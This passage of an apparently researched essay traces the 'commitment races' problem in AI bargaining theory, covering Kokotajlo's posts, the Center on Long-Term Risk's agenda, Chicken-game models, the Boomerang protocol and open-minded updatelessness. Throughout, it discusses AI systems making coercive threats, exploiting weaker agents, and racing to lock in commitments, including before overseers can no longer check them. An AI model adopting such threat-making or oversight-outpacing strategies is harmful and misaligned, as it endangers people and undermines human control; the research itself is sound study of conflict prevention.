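- AIs could put off the dangerous part of their thinking. An AI might continue to reason about everything else while avoiding the question of what hostile agents are likely to commit to, until it has found a good way to bargain.
- They could learn from history. Some cultures let people bind themselves by oath and took status away from those who broke their word, and many have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding exploiters.
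- The incentive to bully depends on who else is around. It is very strong for an agent that expects to meet only consequentialists. If many others have defences against exploitation, bullying wastes resources, starts fights, and may lead the others to gang up on the bully in advance.

The last of these led him to call consequentialism "a repulsor state, not an attractor state". An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being the kind of agent that gives in to them, so agents tend to move away from consequentialism. He also thought that realistic agents, biological or artificial, don't start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, because evolution or learning will have left them with some defences. He counted himself among the non-consequentialists, saying that he had inherited commitments that served his ancestors well and would rather keep them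 for now than try to become something else.

This amends the 2019 argument, in which going updateless early was the main danger. In the later version, an agent that abandons consequentialism may also become safer to deal with. But DiGiovanni's point still applies, because an agent that stops giving in may also stop compromising. Kokotajlo acknowledged that an agent has an incentive to commit first whether it wants to exploit others or protect itself from them. He suspected that various asymmetries favour fair and cooperative agents, but he wasn't confident that their combined effect was strong enough to dissolve the problem.

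He nevertheless expected AIs to build a society at least as good at cooperating as dath ilan. Dai found this much too optimistic. He thought people were terrible at resisting threats: many give in to the threat of hell, film heroes give in to villains, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and most philosophers seem inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. AIs that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better, and future threats would be unlike anything human evolution or history had prepared them for. He could imagine a top tier of superintelligences, from unusually wise or lucky civilisations, that cooperated with each other and exploited everyone else.

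Kokotajlo answered that society mostly functions even though people are bad at this. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping isn't a major problem, because governments suppress it and practice a much milder version themselves by imprisoning people who don't pay their taxes. If AIs took over and were only as competent as people, he expected them to talk, squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually set up a stable government.

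Dai replied that exploitation today is limited because exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and watch for rebellions. A superintelligence could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed that such differences exist and said he was keen to study them. He was more excited by research on such historical analogies than by the game theory and bargaining solutions that people interested in the topic usually turned to, though he thought both were useful.

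He still counted the problem among his top priorities, perhaps as the highest. He thought much of the risk of AI leading to really nasty conflict on Earth came from two possibilities. The first was that AIs would defer to people and handle threats no better than people do. The second was that people would build naive consequentialists, knowingly or not, and release them. He thought the second was possibly more likely, and it frightened him more because such AIs could do worse than the average human.

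## How the Center on Long-Term Risk took up the problem, 2019 to 2022

While readers of Less Wrong argued over whether sensible agents would race at all, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began to plan for the possibility that AI systems would. On 27 November 2018, its grant fund had given Kokotajlo, a philosophy PhD student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, $27,450 to free him from a year of teaching. The grant would double the hours he could spend on research. The fund's managers wrote on the *CLR Fund* page that he would mainly study acausal interactions between AI systems, a subject on which only a handful of people had done scholarly work.

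Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* appeared nine months later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) listed it as one of the group's two public pieces of work in 2019 on conflict between advanced AI systems. The other was a long research agenda that restated the problem as a set of questions about policy and AI design.

### Why the group worries about threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aims to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the preface to its research agenda, CLR named malevolence, accident and conflict as possible causes, and judged conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. Its main concern was strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people assisted by AI.

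An AI that only wants paperclips does not value suffering in itself, but it may threaten to hurt people so that an AI that cares about them will give it metal. People suffer if the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, and a commitment race makes this more likely.

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* covered the agenda, with a comment that threats and conflict were the most plausible route to s-risks, since an amoral AI would otherwise have little reason to want people to suffer rather than not exist. But according to the comment, this work was the best choice only for someone who thinks s-risks far outweigh the risk of extinction. Others would do more good by working on the problem of AIs that don't care about people, which is a more likely failure and easier to address with technical work.

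Another reader asked whether the concern with suffering led to different technical goals. Jesse Clifton, the agenda's main author, replied that it affected priorities, but that he had tried to choose directions that would also be valuable to people who didn't share that concern. This probably explains why most of the agenda reads as general research on cooperation.

### Commitment races in the agenda

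Clifton, who was studying for a PhD in statistics, joined CLR part-time in 2019. The group published his agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, on the forum in instalments starting that December. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agenda covers both powerful AI agents and people who rely on narrower AI tools, because Clifton thought either could end up in catastrophic conflict.

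The section on strategy and governance discusses commitment races by name. Clifton illustrated them with drivers throwing out their steering wheels, and added that the people overseeing an AI might also want it to commit early. He then asked when mutual transparency makes such races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to each build one without knowing about the other's. But a doomsday device deters only those who know about it, so being watched is also a reason to build one.

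A small model shows how these effects combine. Suppose Anna and Ben each get one chance to throw out the steering wheel. One gets the chance slightly earlier, but neither knows which of them it is. With probability *t*, the later driver sees what the earlier one did. A driver who sees the other's wheel fly out keeps their own, and any driver who still has a wheel at the end swerves. A driver who has seen nothing throws out the wheel with probability *x*. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash), throwing it out is better as long as 10*x*(1 − *t*) is below 1. So *x* settles at 1/(10(1 − *t*)), or at 1 once *t* reaches 0.9. The drivers crash with probability *x*²(1 − *t*).

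| Chance of noticing the other's move | Chance that a driver who has seen nothing throws out the wheel | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Better visibility makes crashes more common until it reaches 90 per cent, because each driver grows more confident that the other will notice and yield. Beyond that point, further improvements prevent more crashes than they encourage. The model is very simple, but it suggests that a treaty giving rivals a fairly good view of each other's AI systems could be worse than no treaty.

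Clifton also asked what would happen if people or AIs could commit themselves to anything they liked. The law generally lets people bind themselves by contract, but it doesn't let someone who makes a threat ask to be jailed if he fails to carry it out. Clifton wanted to know how much society benefits from this restriction, and suggested studying how nuclear weapons had changed bargaining between states. He was wary of the research itself, since a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common.

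### What would make an AI's threats credible

Game theorists usually expect rational agents to ignore one-off threats because, as Roko's critics argued, carrying out a threat that has already failed gains the threatener nothing. In the agenda's section on credibility, the Effective Altruism Foundation, then CLR's parent organisation, described several ways a threat could still be credible. An agent that makes threats repeatedly can build a reputation for carrying them out. AIs trained among many other agents might acquire habits like those of people, who typically reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game even though this costs them money. An agent may also be able to remove its own option of backing down.

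AI might also make credibility harder to establish. People show anger in ways that are difficult to fake, but AIs have no such signals, so their commitments may be believable only if others can interpret their inner workings. In Kokotajlo's argument, an AI rushes to commit because it may learn of somebody else's commitment. Clifton asked whether AIs that were becoming harder for their overseers to understand would have a further reason to hurry, because they would want to make commitments while the overseers could still check them.

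The agenda also draws on program games, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both do so, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching programs. Reading the other player's code only helps if that code controls what the player does. Clifton imagined two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each can inspect the other's program, but unless it can also check that the program's output moves the other's arm, it can't be sure which button the other will press. Tim Freeman had asked years earlier how one AI could prove its source code to another, and Clifton's example shows that such a proof might not be enough.

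The agenda's most direct answer to the race is an example called "careful commitments", in which Clifton treated the choice of whether to commit as a game of Chicken. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 1. If only one commits to carrying out a threat unless it gets the prize, that agent gets the whole prize. If neither commits, they share it equally. If both commit, they carry out their threats and each loses 4.5. In the symmetrical solution, each agent commits one time in ten and gets 0.45 on average.

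Clifton proposed that an agent could make a milder commitment, to carry out its threat only if the other agent rejects a particular split. Any split that gives each side more than 0.45 is better for both than the original game. If both use the same rule to choose the split, both should prefer the milder commitment, and neither carries out its threat.

He called the mechanism brittle because it fails if the agents use different rules or estimate each other's payoffs differently. The two rules he mentioned were the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, over which the AIs in Kokotajlo's example went to war. He thought agents might do better to commit to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, than to a single split.

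A further objection is that an agent values the original game at 0.45 only if it puts the chance that the other commits at 10 per cent. An agent that puts it at 2 per cent expects 0.89 from demanding everything, so it would turn down an equal split. Agents early in a race are likely to make such low estimates, because each hopes that the other hasn't committed yet.

### Commitment as the cure for war

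Clifton took much of his framework from international relations, where a standard explanation of war is that states cannot commit to agreements. Suppose countries A and B claim a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. Both would do better by dividing the territory 60 to 40, so it is puzzling that rational states ever fight.

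In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations for why rational states go to war. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, the sides may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. Clifton thought the first two more plausible, because rivals can draw lots for an indivisible prize.

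In one of his examples, both countries trust a war simulator. They run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner, so A gets it 60 per cent of the time and both countries avoid the losses of a war. But if A loses the simulation, it gets nothing, and fighting a real war would still be worth 50 to it. The arrangement works only if the countries can bind themselves to accept the result.

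A shift in power can also lead to war, even if A and B can divide the land. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 next year. War would then be worth 60 to B, so B would accept no less, and A could expect at most 40. Fighting now is worth 50 to A, so it attacks. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 55, but B can't guarantee today that it will honour the deal when it is stronger.

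Commitment would prevent the war in this example, whereas in Kokotajlo's argument it causes war. B would make its promise after an agreement, and A wants B to make it. In a commitment race, each AI independently binds itself to demands before hearing what the other would accept. But an AI that could rewrite its code to always keep treaties could also rewrite it to never accept less than 90 per cent.

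The philosopher Simon Goldstein later used the same bargaining model to study war between people and AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he argued that information failures and commitment problems would both be especially likely in such a conflict, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works.

### From an agenda to a research programme

CLR took its present name in 2020, when it combined the s-risk work of the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute. That year it published Anni Leskelä's post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), which classifies the ways AI systems could commit themselves in a world with several powerful AIs and discusses the practical problems with each.

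Kokotajlo also joined the group as a full-time researcher in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. The publications it lists for him deal with AI takeover, economic growth and persuasion, and the work it lists for him for 2021 is mostly about forecasting AI. He published little on commitment races while at CLR, apart from the notes he added to his 2019 post.

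Kokotajlo led an online meetup about commitment races on 7 February 2021. According to the announcement by Raemon (2021), *Meetup*, the discussion would cover how dire the problem is, how people should try to solve it, and how it relates to equilibrium selection, bargaining and "multi-multi alignment", which means aligning many AI systems with many people. Equilibrium selection is the question of which stable outcome agents will settle on when a game has several, as Chicken does. By then, Kokotajlo's topic and Clifton's were being described in some of the same terms.

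In March 2021, Clifton wrote an overview of the group's work on systems with several agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk listed five things in it that could lead intelligent agents into conflict:

- uncertainty about each other's strength or resolve
- an inability to commit to an agreement
- mistaking another agent's action for a betrayal and punishing it
- incompatible commitments, like those of two drivers who both drive straight
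- lacking the motivation to find agreements, or wanting to harm others for its own sake

Only the last would be a failure to give an AI the right goals. The other four could lead two AIs to war even if each did exactly what its owners wanted. The commitment races problem appears under incompatible commitments, as one way they could arise.

Clifton's team had also produced something like Kokotajlo's war over fairness in trained AI systems. Julian Stastny and his co-authors studied games in which both players gain by cooperating but prefer different ways of doing it. In one, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The agents learned by a method called LOLA, in which each agent takes into account how its moves affect what the other learns. Agents that had trained together cooperated. When the researchers paired agents from separate training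 runs, to imitate AIs from different developers, both agents often did worse than they could have. Agents from separate runs did much better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because that game has one obvious way to cooperate.

The experiments show that agents can clash even when neither is trying to exploit the other. However, the agents had learned different habits in training and had no reason to commit to them early, so the experiments aren't evidence of a race. Stastny's group offered a partial solution, in which an AI learns a policy for each of several ideas of fairness, then follows a further protocol with the other AI to choose between them. CLR presented the work at two workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, under the title *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

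Another proposal was collaborative game specification, in which agents first agree on a model of their situation and then apply a formal rule to it. This could settle disagreements over whether a threat is credible, but Clifton acknowledged that agents might still arrive with incompatible commitments. CLR therefore wanted AI developers to agree in advance on the standards their systems would use in bargaining, whereas Yudkowsky and Dai had looked for a decision theory that would resolve such conflicts by itself.

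Clifton also considered whether people should leave all this to more capable AIs, a question DiGiovanni took up again two years later. Clifton accepted that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but he thought developers might lose control of AI early and never have trustworthy superintelligent help. Even if early AIs were aligned, they would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and they might lock in habits that prevented good bargaining later. He also thought competition might leave little time to work out solutions.

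In October 2021, CLR's fund granted about $251,000 to the University of Michigan for Michael Wellman's research on designing and evaluating bargaining agents. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reported that a new foundation, partly on CLR's advice, had committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Clifton led a team studying the causes of conflict. Kokotajlo, also a research lead, planned to study AI forecasting and whether future agents would cooperate with similar agents in distant places, an idea Oesterheld had developed in 2017. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he left for OpenAI in 2022.

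### Why capable agents might still fight

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a sequence of posts dated 14 September, addressed the objection that very capable AIs would avoid wars that hurt them. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defined a costly conflict as one where every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. He then asked how agents that maximise expected utility could still end up in such a conflict.

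Setting aside a few implausible cases, he found three causes: private information that agents don't disclose, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination. His central example of miscoordination is incompatible commitments, for which he referred readers to Kokotajlo's post. If each agent thinks the other is likely enough to be flexible, both may demand too much, like the two updateless AIs that each insist on 9 units out of 10.

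Clifton took seriously the hope that AIs would be much better than people at honest disclosure and binding agreements. For example, two AIs might hesitate to reveal everything about their military strength, because this would expose their weaknesses. They could instead copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies send back only what a deal required. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

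But he gave several reasons why AIs might fail to use such methods. Designing an AI that others can inspect may take time, and an AI that spent that time could fall behind its rivals. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other's workings or foresee the conflicts they are heading for. Even very advanced AIs might be limited by computation. If others can learn how willing a civilisation is to fight only by running a simulation that takes a great deal of computation, that civilisation may be unable to prove its resolve to anyone.

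The first two reasons apply mostly to the early period of advanced AI, which is also when Kokotajlo had expected the most dangerous commitments. But all three explain why agents might lack openness or the ability to make binding agreements. Clifton wrote that incompatible commitments are a separate problem that no amount of openness or credibility can remove, because agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others have committed to.

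He suggested that conditional commitments could reduce the damage. Agents could commit in advance to try a second bargaining procedure if their demands are incompatible, and a third if that fails. In the earlier 10-unit example, X demands 6.25 and Y demands 5, which exceeds the total by 1.25. If both had also committed to reduce their demands equally to remove any excess, X would get 5.625 and Y 4.375, and there would be no war. This works only if both have chosen compatible fallbacks, and an agent that expects to compromise has a reason to start with a higher demand.

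Clifton was cautious about giving AIs more power to bind themselves. Perfect commitment and disclosure might eliminate some causes of war, but partial improvements could make things worse, for instance by making threats more credible and therefore more common. He preferred to build AIs that reason carefully about commitments and limit the harm when commitments conflict. People might write an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitment to encourage in an AI and which to discourage. The manual would only have to keep early AIs from locking in a disaster before they had thought enough to bargain well, not solve bargaining itself.

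Clifton described an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything other than its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would fight as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to commit itself. He thought such extreme agents unlikely, but milder versions would make every other cause of conflict worse. AI training might produce unforgiving agents, because if developers select the agents that score highest relative to the others, an agent can gain by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own.

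Clifton's account is in some ways more secure than Kokotajlo's because it doesn't require agents that give in to every credible threat, and it doesn't depend on logical time, updatelessness or agents that never meet. Maximisers of expected utility can make incompatible demands if they are uncertain about each other. But the account does little to explain why agents would rush to commit. Two agents could clash in the way Clifton describes even if they had thought for as long as they liked and then committed at the same moment. Kokotajlo worried that agents would cut their thinking short to commit first. Clifton's advice about careful reasoning addresses that danger, but his taxonomy doesn't list it separately.

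CLR continued to study acausal questions, mostly as a separate subject. The agenda covered acausal reasoning in its last section, on the foundations of rational agency, well away from the discussion of commitment races. By the end of 2022, AI conflict was one research programme and cooperation between distant agents was another, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022).

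## Attempts to delay or revise commitments, 2023 and 2024

Clifton concluded in 2022 that agents will sometimes have to commit while they are uncertain about what others have committed to. Over the next two years, researchers at CLR and a few collaborators looked for ways to make such commitments less dangerous. One approach was to delay when a commitment becomes binding, and another was to let an agent revise its policy without losing the advantage of having one. Both developed the idea, from the discussion under Kokotajlo's 2019 post, that an agent could commit to a procedure rather than a demand.

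### Committing to a procedure

One commenter on the 2019 post thought the race combined two problems, that agents commit before they know much about the world and that they may prefer different settlements. The commenter thought an agent could avoid the first problem with a conditional commitment, whose content depends on later information. The agent would commit now only to agreeing on a model of the situation with whomever it meets, based on what they know by then, and to applying a bargaining rule to that model, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It could then keep thinking for as long as it liked.

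The commenter accepted that this leaves the second problem unsolved. In the 10-unit example, even if X and Y agreed that Y can use no more than 6 units, X would still hold out for 6.25 and Y for 5. Other agents might also have committed to a way of agreeing on models that this agent had never thought of.

Kokotajlo found the proposal reasonable but had questions, such as what to do about an otherwise cooperative agent that doesn't want to agree on a model. He said he was still "feeling burned" by commitments that had seemed good and turned out to be dangerous. The commenter suggested giving the AI a trusted "deliberation module" to weigh arguments. The AI would follow its procedure unless the other side offered reasons that convinced the module. Kokotajlo liked this as long as the module was neither a coward nor a bully, meaning it should reason about universal principles rather than expected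 results, because a module that cared only about results would accept "I will start a war unless you agree" as an excellent reason.

Another reader thought conditional commitments removed the problem altogether. In this reader's view, an early commitment is dangerous only because the agent may be wrong about the world, so the agent should make it depend on the information it has. The agent can even allow for other agents' commitments that it has never thought of, as long as those agents can predict how it will react when it finds out. The reader argued that people need rigid oaths because they look for excuses and are hard to predict, and didn't expect superintelligences to have these problems.

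Kokotajlo replied that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and the agent has to decide what the conditions are. An agent might resolve to retaliate against some act unless a listed exception applies, but thinking of the right exceptions may take a very long time. Meanwhile, it may realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten it whatever it commits to, and if it is a coward, it will add an exception for that agent. This gives it a reason to finish the list early, which restarts the race.

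For example, suppose Y holds out for its Nash share of 5 units except against agents that sincerely follow a different rule. If X sincerely follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Y accepts 3.75 units and they avoid war. But Y would also give 9 units to an agent that sincerely adopted a rule entitling it to 9. Y could limit the exception to a few respectable rules, but it would have to choose them before learning which rules others had adopted. Otherwise, each new agent that refused to compromise would give Y a reason to add another rule.

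The reader answered that theories like UDT have to solve this problem anyway, and that allowing exceptions doesn't make it harder. That is probably true, but allowing exceptions doesn't make the problem easier either.

A third commenter wanted an escape clause for honest mistakes. The agent would refuse to give in to bullying, as best it could currently define it, but would make allowances if it met an idea of fairness it hadn't considered. If it had already punished somebody wrongly, it could pay compensation and offer costly proof that it wasn't just changing its story. The commenter noted two difficulties. A distant agent that simulates this one for only 100 steps will never learn that it would have apologised at step 101. The other side can also set a deadline too short for second thoughts, like a salesman whose offer expires when the customer leaves the shop. Kokotajlo said these ideas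 resembled the ones he favoured, but that they might have undiscovered flaws and developers would still have to make sure their AI followed them.

### The Boomerang protocol

*Boomerang* (2023) describes a system that guarantees agents time to reconsider. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gets one last chance to catch it when it comes back a minute later. The author wrote it under Clifton's mentorship during SERI MATS 3.0, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers.

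Agents make their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. The system must establish when each agent published its commitment, and committing through it must be cheaper or more credible than committing elsewhere. There are three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment. It submits a cryptographic hash of the decision, a kind of fingerprint that conceals the decision but later lets everyone check that the agent hasn't changed it. The agent reveals the decision once the period is over. Anyone who finds out the decision earlier can cancel the commitment.
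3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's waiting period ends first.

The post applies these rules to a game of Chicken between Alice and Bob. A crash scores −100 for each of them, driving straight while the other swerves scores 10, and swerving into a shrubbery scores −20. The waiting period is one minute, and the cars are three minutes apart.

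| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to driving straight |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't noticed this in time, does the same |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision: withdraw if Alice doesn't |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision: confirm |
| 1:01 | Alice's waiting period ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's waiting period ends |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers, so her commitment binds, Bob's lapses, and he swerves |

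Without the waiting period, both would already have been doomed at 0:02. The same accident happens in Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, where each party swears an oath before learning of the other's.

Bob could have confirmed his commitment whatever Alice did, but his conditional decision gives him the same result if she withdraws and −20 instead of −100 if she doesn't. Confirming regardless could help him only by frightening Alice into withdrawing. The second rule is meant to prevent this by letting her cancel his commitment if he tells her before 1:01 that he will drive straight whatever she does.

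Alice can't see Bob's decision, so she has to guess. If there is a chance *c* that he has confirmed regardless, she averages 10 − 110*c* by confirming and gets −20 by withdrawing, so she should confirm if *c* is below about 27 per cent. The author expected *c* to be low because both drivers know who was first, only the second can make a conditional decision, and everyone would come to think the second driver is supposed to make one.

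The drivers avoid a crash, but the result is still poor because both chose their commitments with almost no thought. Suppose Bob realises at 0:37 that both could stop, and that he could publicly declare Alice the tougher driver and give her one point. He would then get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. But Alice has to give up her commitment to accept, and she can't trust Bob to keep his promise, because his new commitment becomes final after hers and under the third rule she can't make her decision depend on it.

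The author therefore added a fourth rule, which lets an agent allow an earlier commitment to depend on its own. Alice can then submit the decision "withdraw if Bob keeps his new promise". She can also refuse the option, because her inability to respond to Bob puts the pressure on him.

### What Boomerang leaves open

The author acknowledged that such a system easily produces new races. If agents could end their waiting periods early, they would race to do so. An agent that submits its hidden decision immediately gives a weak sign that it won't back down, so the system would have to set an earliest time for submissions. The fourth rule leads to haggling, in which Alice may keep rejecting offers until there is no time for another. If commitments can depend on later ones, they can also depend on each other in a circle.

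Reputation is harder to deal with. An agent might confirm regardless and accept a crash now so that others will yield to it in later games. Making all agents anonymous would prevent this, but it would also destroy good reputations. If the system erased only the identities of ruthless agents, a new identity would be a sign of ruthlessness. An agent could also announce its decision in public and pay a reliable go-between to submit the hidden version. Everyone would believe the announcement, but only the go-between would have proof of the decision, so nobody could cancel the commitment.

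The author thought the hardest part would be getting agents to use the system. An agent that could commit faster elsewhere would have a reason to do so, and punishing it would be a burden that each of the other agents would rather leave to someone else. The author recommended starting early, because an agent that already has an advantage will oppose the rules, while agents that don't yet know who will have it may accept them.

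In the comments, a user called Dagon objected that a commitment an agent can withdraw is only a statement of intent, and that Alice would prefer a real one. A defender of the protocol replied that Alice loses nothing, because her commitment becomes final before Bob's and he can't influence her decision. The defender added that the power to withdraw helps Bob, who committed only because the news of her commitment reached him late. Dagon answered that delayed news was a major departure from the standard problem, and the author edited the post to make it clearer.

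The defence is right about drivers who both use the system, but Dagon's first point remains a problem. The author conceded that committing by other means might be too easy, and that preventing this would take a "crazy amount of cooperation". The protocol also needs a shared clock and a shared record, so it cannot work in the case that worried Kokotajlo most, where agents that never meet make commitments based on one another's predictions.

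### Learning of a possibility too late

Boomerang gives agents a minute to notice that their commitments clash. But an updateless agent fixes a policy for its whole future, and may discover years later that it had overlooked something important. In July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an agent should do in that situation.

They distinguished being uncertain about a possibility from being unaware of it. A board game player may be uncertain which card comes next, or may never have heard of a rule that decides the game. Similarly, an early AI might never have thought of some idea of fairness that another agent holds. The earlier it commits, the more possibilities it is likely to be unaware of, so a commitment race makes the problem worse.

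Their example is a game of Chicken against a predictor who moves first but can foresee exactly what Alice will do. Alice scores 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives straight, −1 if she has to swerve, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor responds in the way that is best for him, so he swerves if Alice's policy is to drive straight whatever he does, but drives straight if she would swerve in response. An updateless Alice therefore resolves always to drive straight.

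Alice might also meet a crazy predictor, who drives straight whatever her policy is. If she is aware of him from the start and puts the chance of meeting him at *p*, always driving straight is worth −10*p* on average and being willing to swerve is worth −1. She should therefore be willing to swerve if *p* is above one in ten.

Now suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She resolves always to drive straight, certain that the predictor will swerve, and then sees him drive straight at her. She considers for the first time that he might be crazy.

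One commenter explained that ordinary updating on evidence can't help her. If she began by assigning a total probability of 1 to the possibilities she knew about, a new one gets 0 however much she observes. She has to draw up new prior probabilities, or "priors", the ones she starts from before observing anything.

Macé and colleagues described two ways an agent can react to becoming aware of something new. A closed-minded agent ignores it and sticks to its plan. This is consistent but dangerous, and sometimes impossible, for instance if a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what priors it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then switches to the one that would have been best under those priors.

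This differs from reacting to the oncoming car. Suppose Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a 5 per cent chance. Always driving straight would then have been worth −0.5 on average, which is better than −1, so she keeps to her plan and drives into the predictor. She does this even though she can be sure he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. If she decides the chance should have been 50 per cent, she swerves.

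The authors mostly left open how she should arrive at either figure. She might treat all the possibilities she knows about as equally likely, which they called unrealistic, or consider what kinds of evolution might have produced the agents she meets. Some philosophers hold that becoming aware of a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Others reply that the new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones.

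### Why accept being exploitable

Others can manipulate an open-minded agent. Suppose Alice is playing Chicken and, if she thought of crazy predictors, would believe there was a 50 per cent chance she was facing one. A normal predictor foresees that if he drives straight, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. He therefore drives straight, whereas he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

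Macé and colleagues therefore compared two open-minded versions of updatelessness. The first always switches to the policy that would have been best under the revised priors. The second also switches, unless switching would make the agent exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy it would have accepted before. In this game, the second version always drives straight. The table gives Alice's scores and her average score if there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictor is crazy.

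| | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version: swerves** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Second version: drives straight** | 0 | −10 | −5 |

They did not prove a general recommendation, but the example shows that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and as well off as possible by its own revised priors. They preferred the first version. If Alice thinks crazy predictors were that likely, she loses four points on average by refusing to swerve, in order to avoid losing one to a normal predictor.

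Dagon was doubtful about this post too, and argued that Alice should have allowed from the start for opponents she hadn't thought of. One of the authors agreed that she could include a catch-all possibility such as "everything I have considered is wrong", and that this might prevent some bad commitments, but said she would still need to know what to do when she became aware of a specific possibility. Dagon also said that a crazy predictor is no different from a normal one who managed to commit first.

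Kokotajlo raised the same point when he objected in the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*. He argued that if all agents revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities, some will see that they can influence the others by committing to strategies nobody has thought of. The others will become aware of these strategies, revise their priors, and conclude that they should have committed to giving in. "It's literally the commitment races problem," he wrote. He added that he had written his 2019 post after a talk with Demski made him realise that going updateless didn't solve the problem.

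The authors' side replied that he was describing the exploitability they had already accepted. They argued that open-mindedness leaves an agent no worse off than full awareness would, because an agent that had known about crazy opponents from the start would also have swerved and been exploited for it. Kokotajlo wasn't reassured, because the same is true of anyone who gives in to ordinary threats. But he thought it plausible that an agent's reconstructed priors are harder to influence than its current beliefs, since actions it had already considered possible wouldn't change them.

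How much this helps depends on the priors. In the Chicken example, a threatener gains nothing from making Alice aware of crazy predictors if she concludes that she should have given them a 5 per cent chance, but wins if one strange opponent convinces her that she should have expected many. The proposal was for agents that commit early because they are afraid to think. It gives them a reason to keep thinking, because their later, better-informed priors will determine what they do. They would still need good principles for setting those priors, which the post takes as given.

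The authors also listed reasons an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded. One was that others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. This reason would apply to an agent in a commitment race.

Demski took up the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, published in August 2024. He began with Omega's coin toss, in which an updateless agent pays if the coin lands heads. A week later Omega asks again, based on the same toss. The agent's prior still gives each side a 50 per cent chance, so it pays again. At $100 a week, an agent that never changes its prior would pay $5,200 in a year over one toss that it knows came up heads.

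The forum's reference page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The 2023 version changed the prior only when the agent became aware of new possibilities or reflected on how priors should be set, as a co-author explained in a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. It wouldn't obviously help with Omega's weekly visits, because the agent was aware of both sides of the coin all along.

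### Soto's argument that the trade-off remains

In February 2024, Martín Soto published *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* in response to a motto he had heard in conversations about AI conflict, that a given problem wouldn't arise because superintelligences would "just be Updateless". It drew on his work with Demski and on discussions of open-minded updatelessness with people at CLR.

Soto argued that every piece of information presents an agent with the choice that had troubled Demski, because using the information helps the agent respond to its situation but lets others who foresee this take advantage of the agent.

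The choice would be easy if the agent could foresee every use of the information. Suppose it wants to avoid learning the trillionth digit of π in case Omega bets on it, and the only other use for the digit is a question on a television quiz show. It can commit to calculating the digit if the host asks, then forgetting it. Real agents can't list every situation they will face, and may not even know what there is to learn.

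An agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence it. If it doesn't, the agent has settled the matter in advance and is being updateless.

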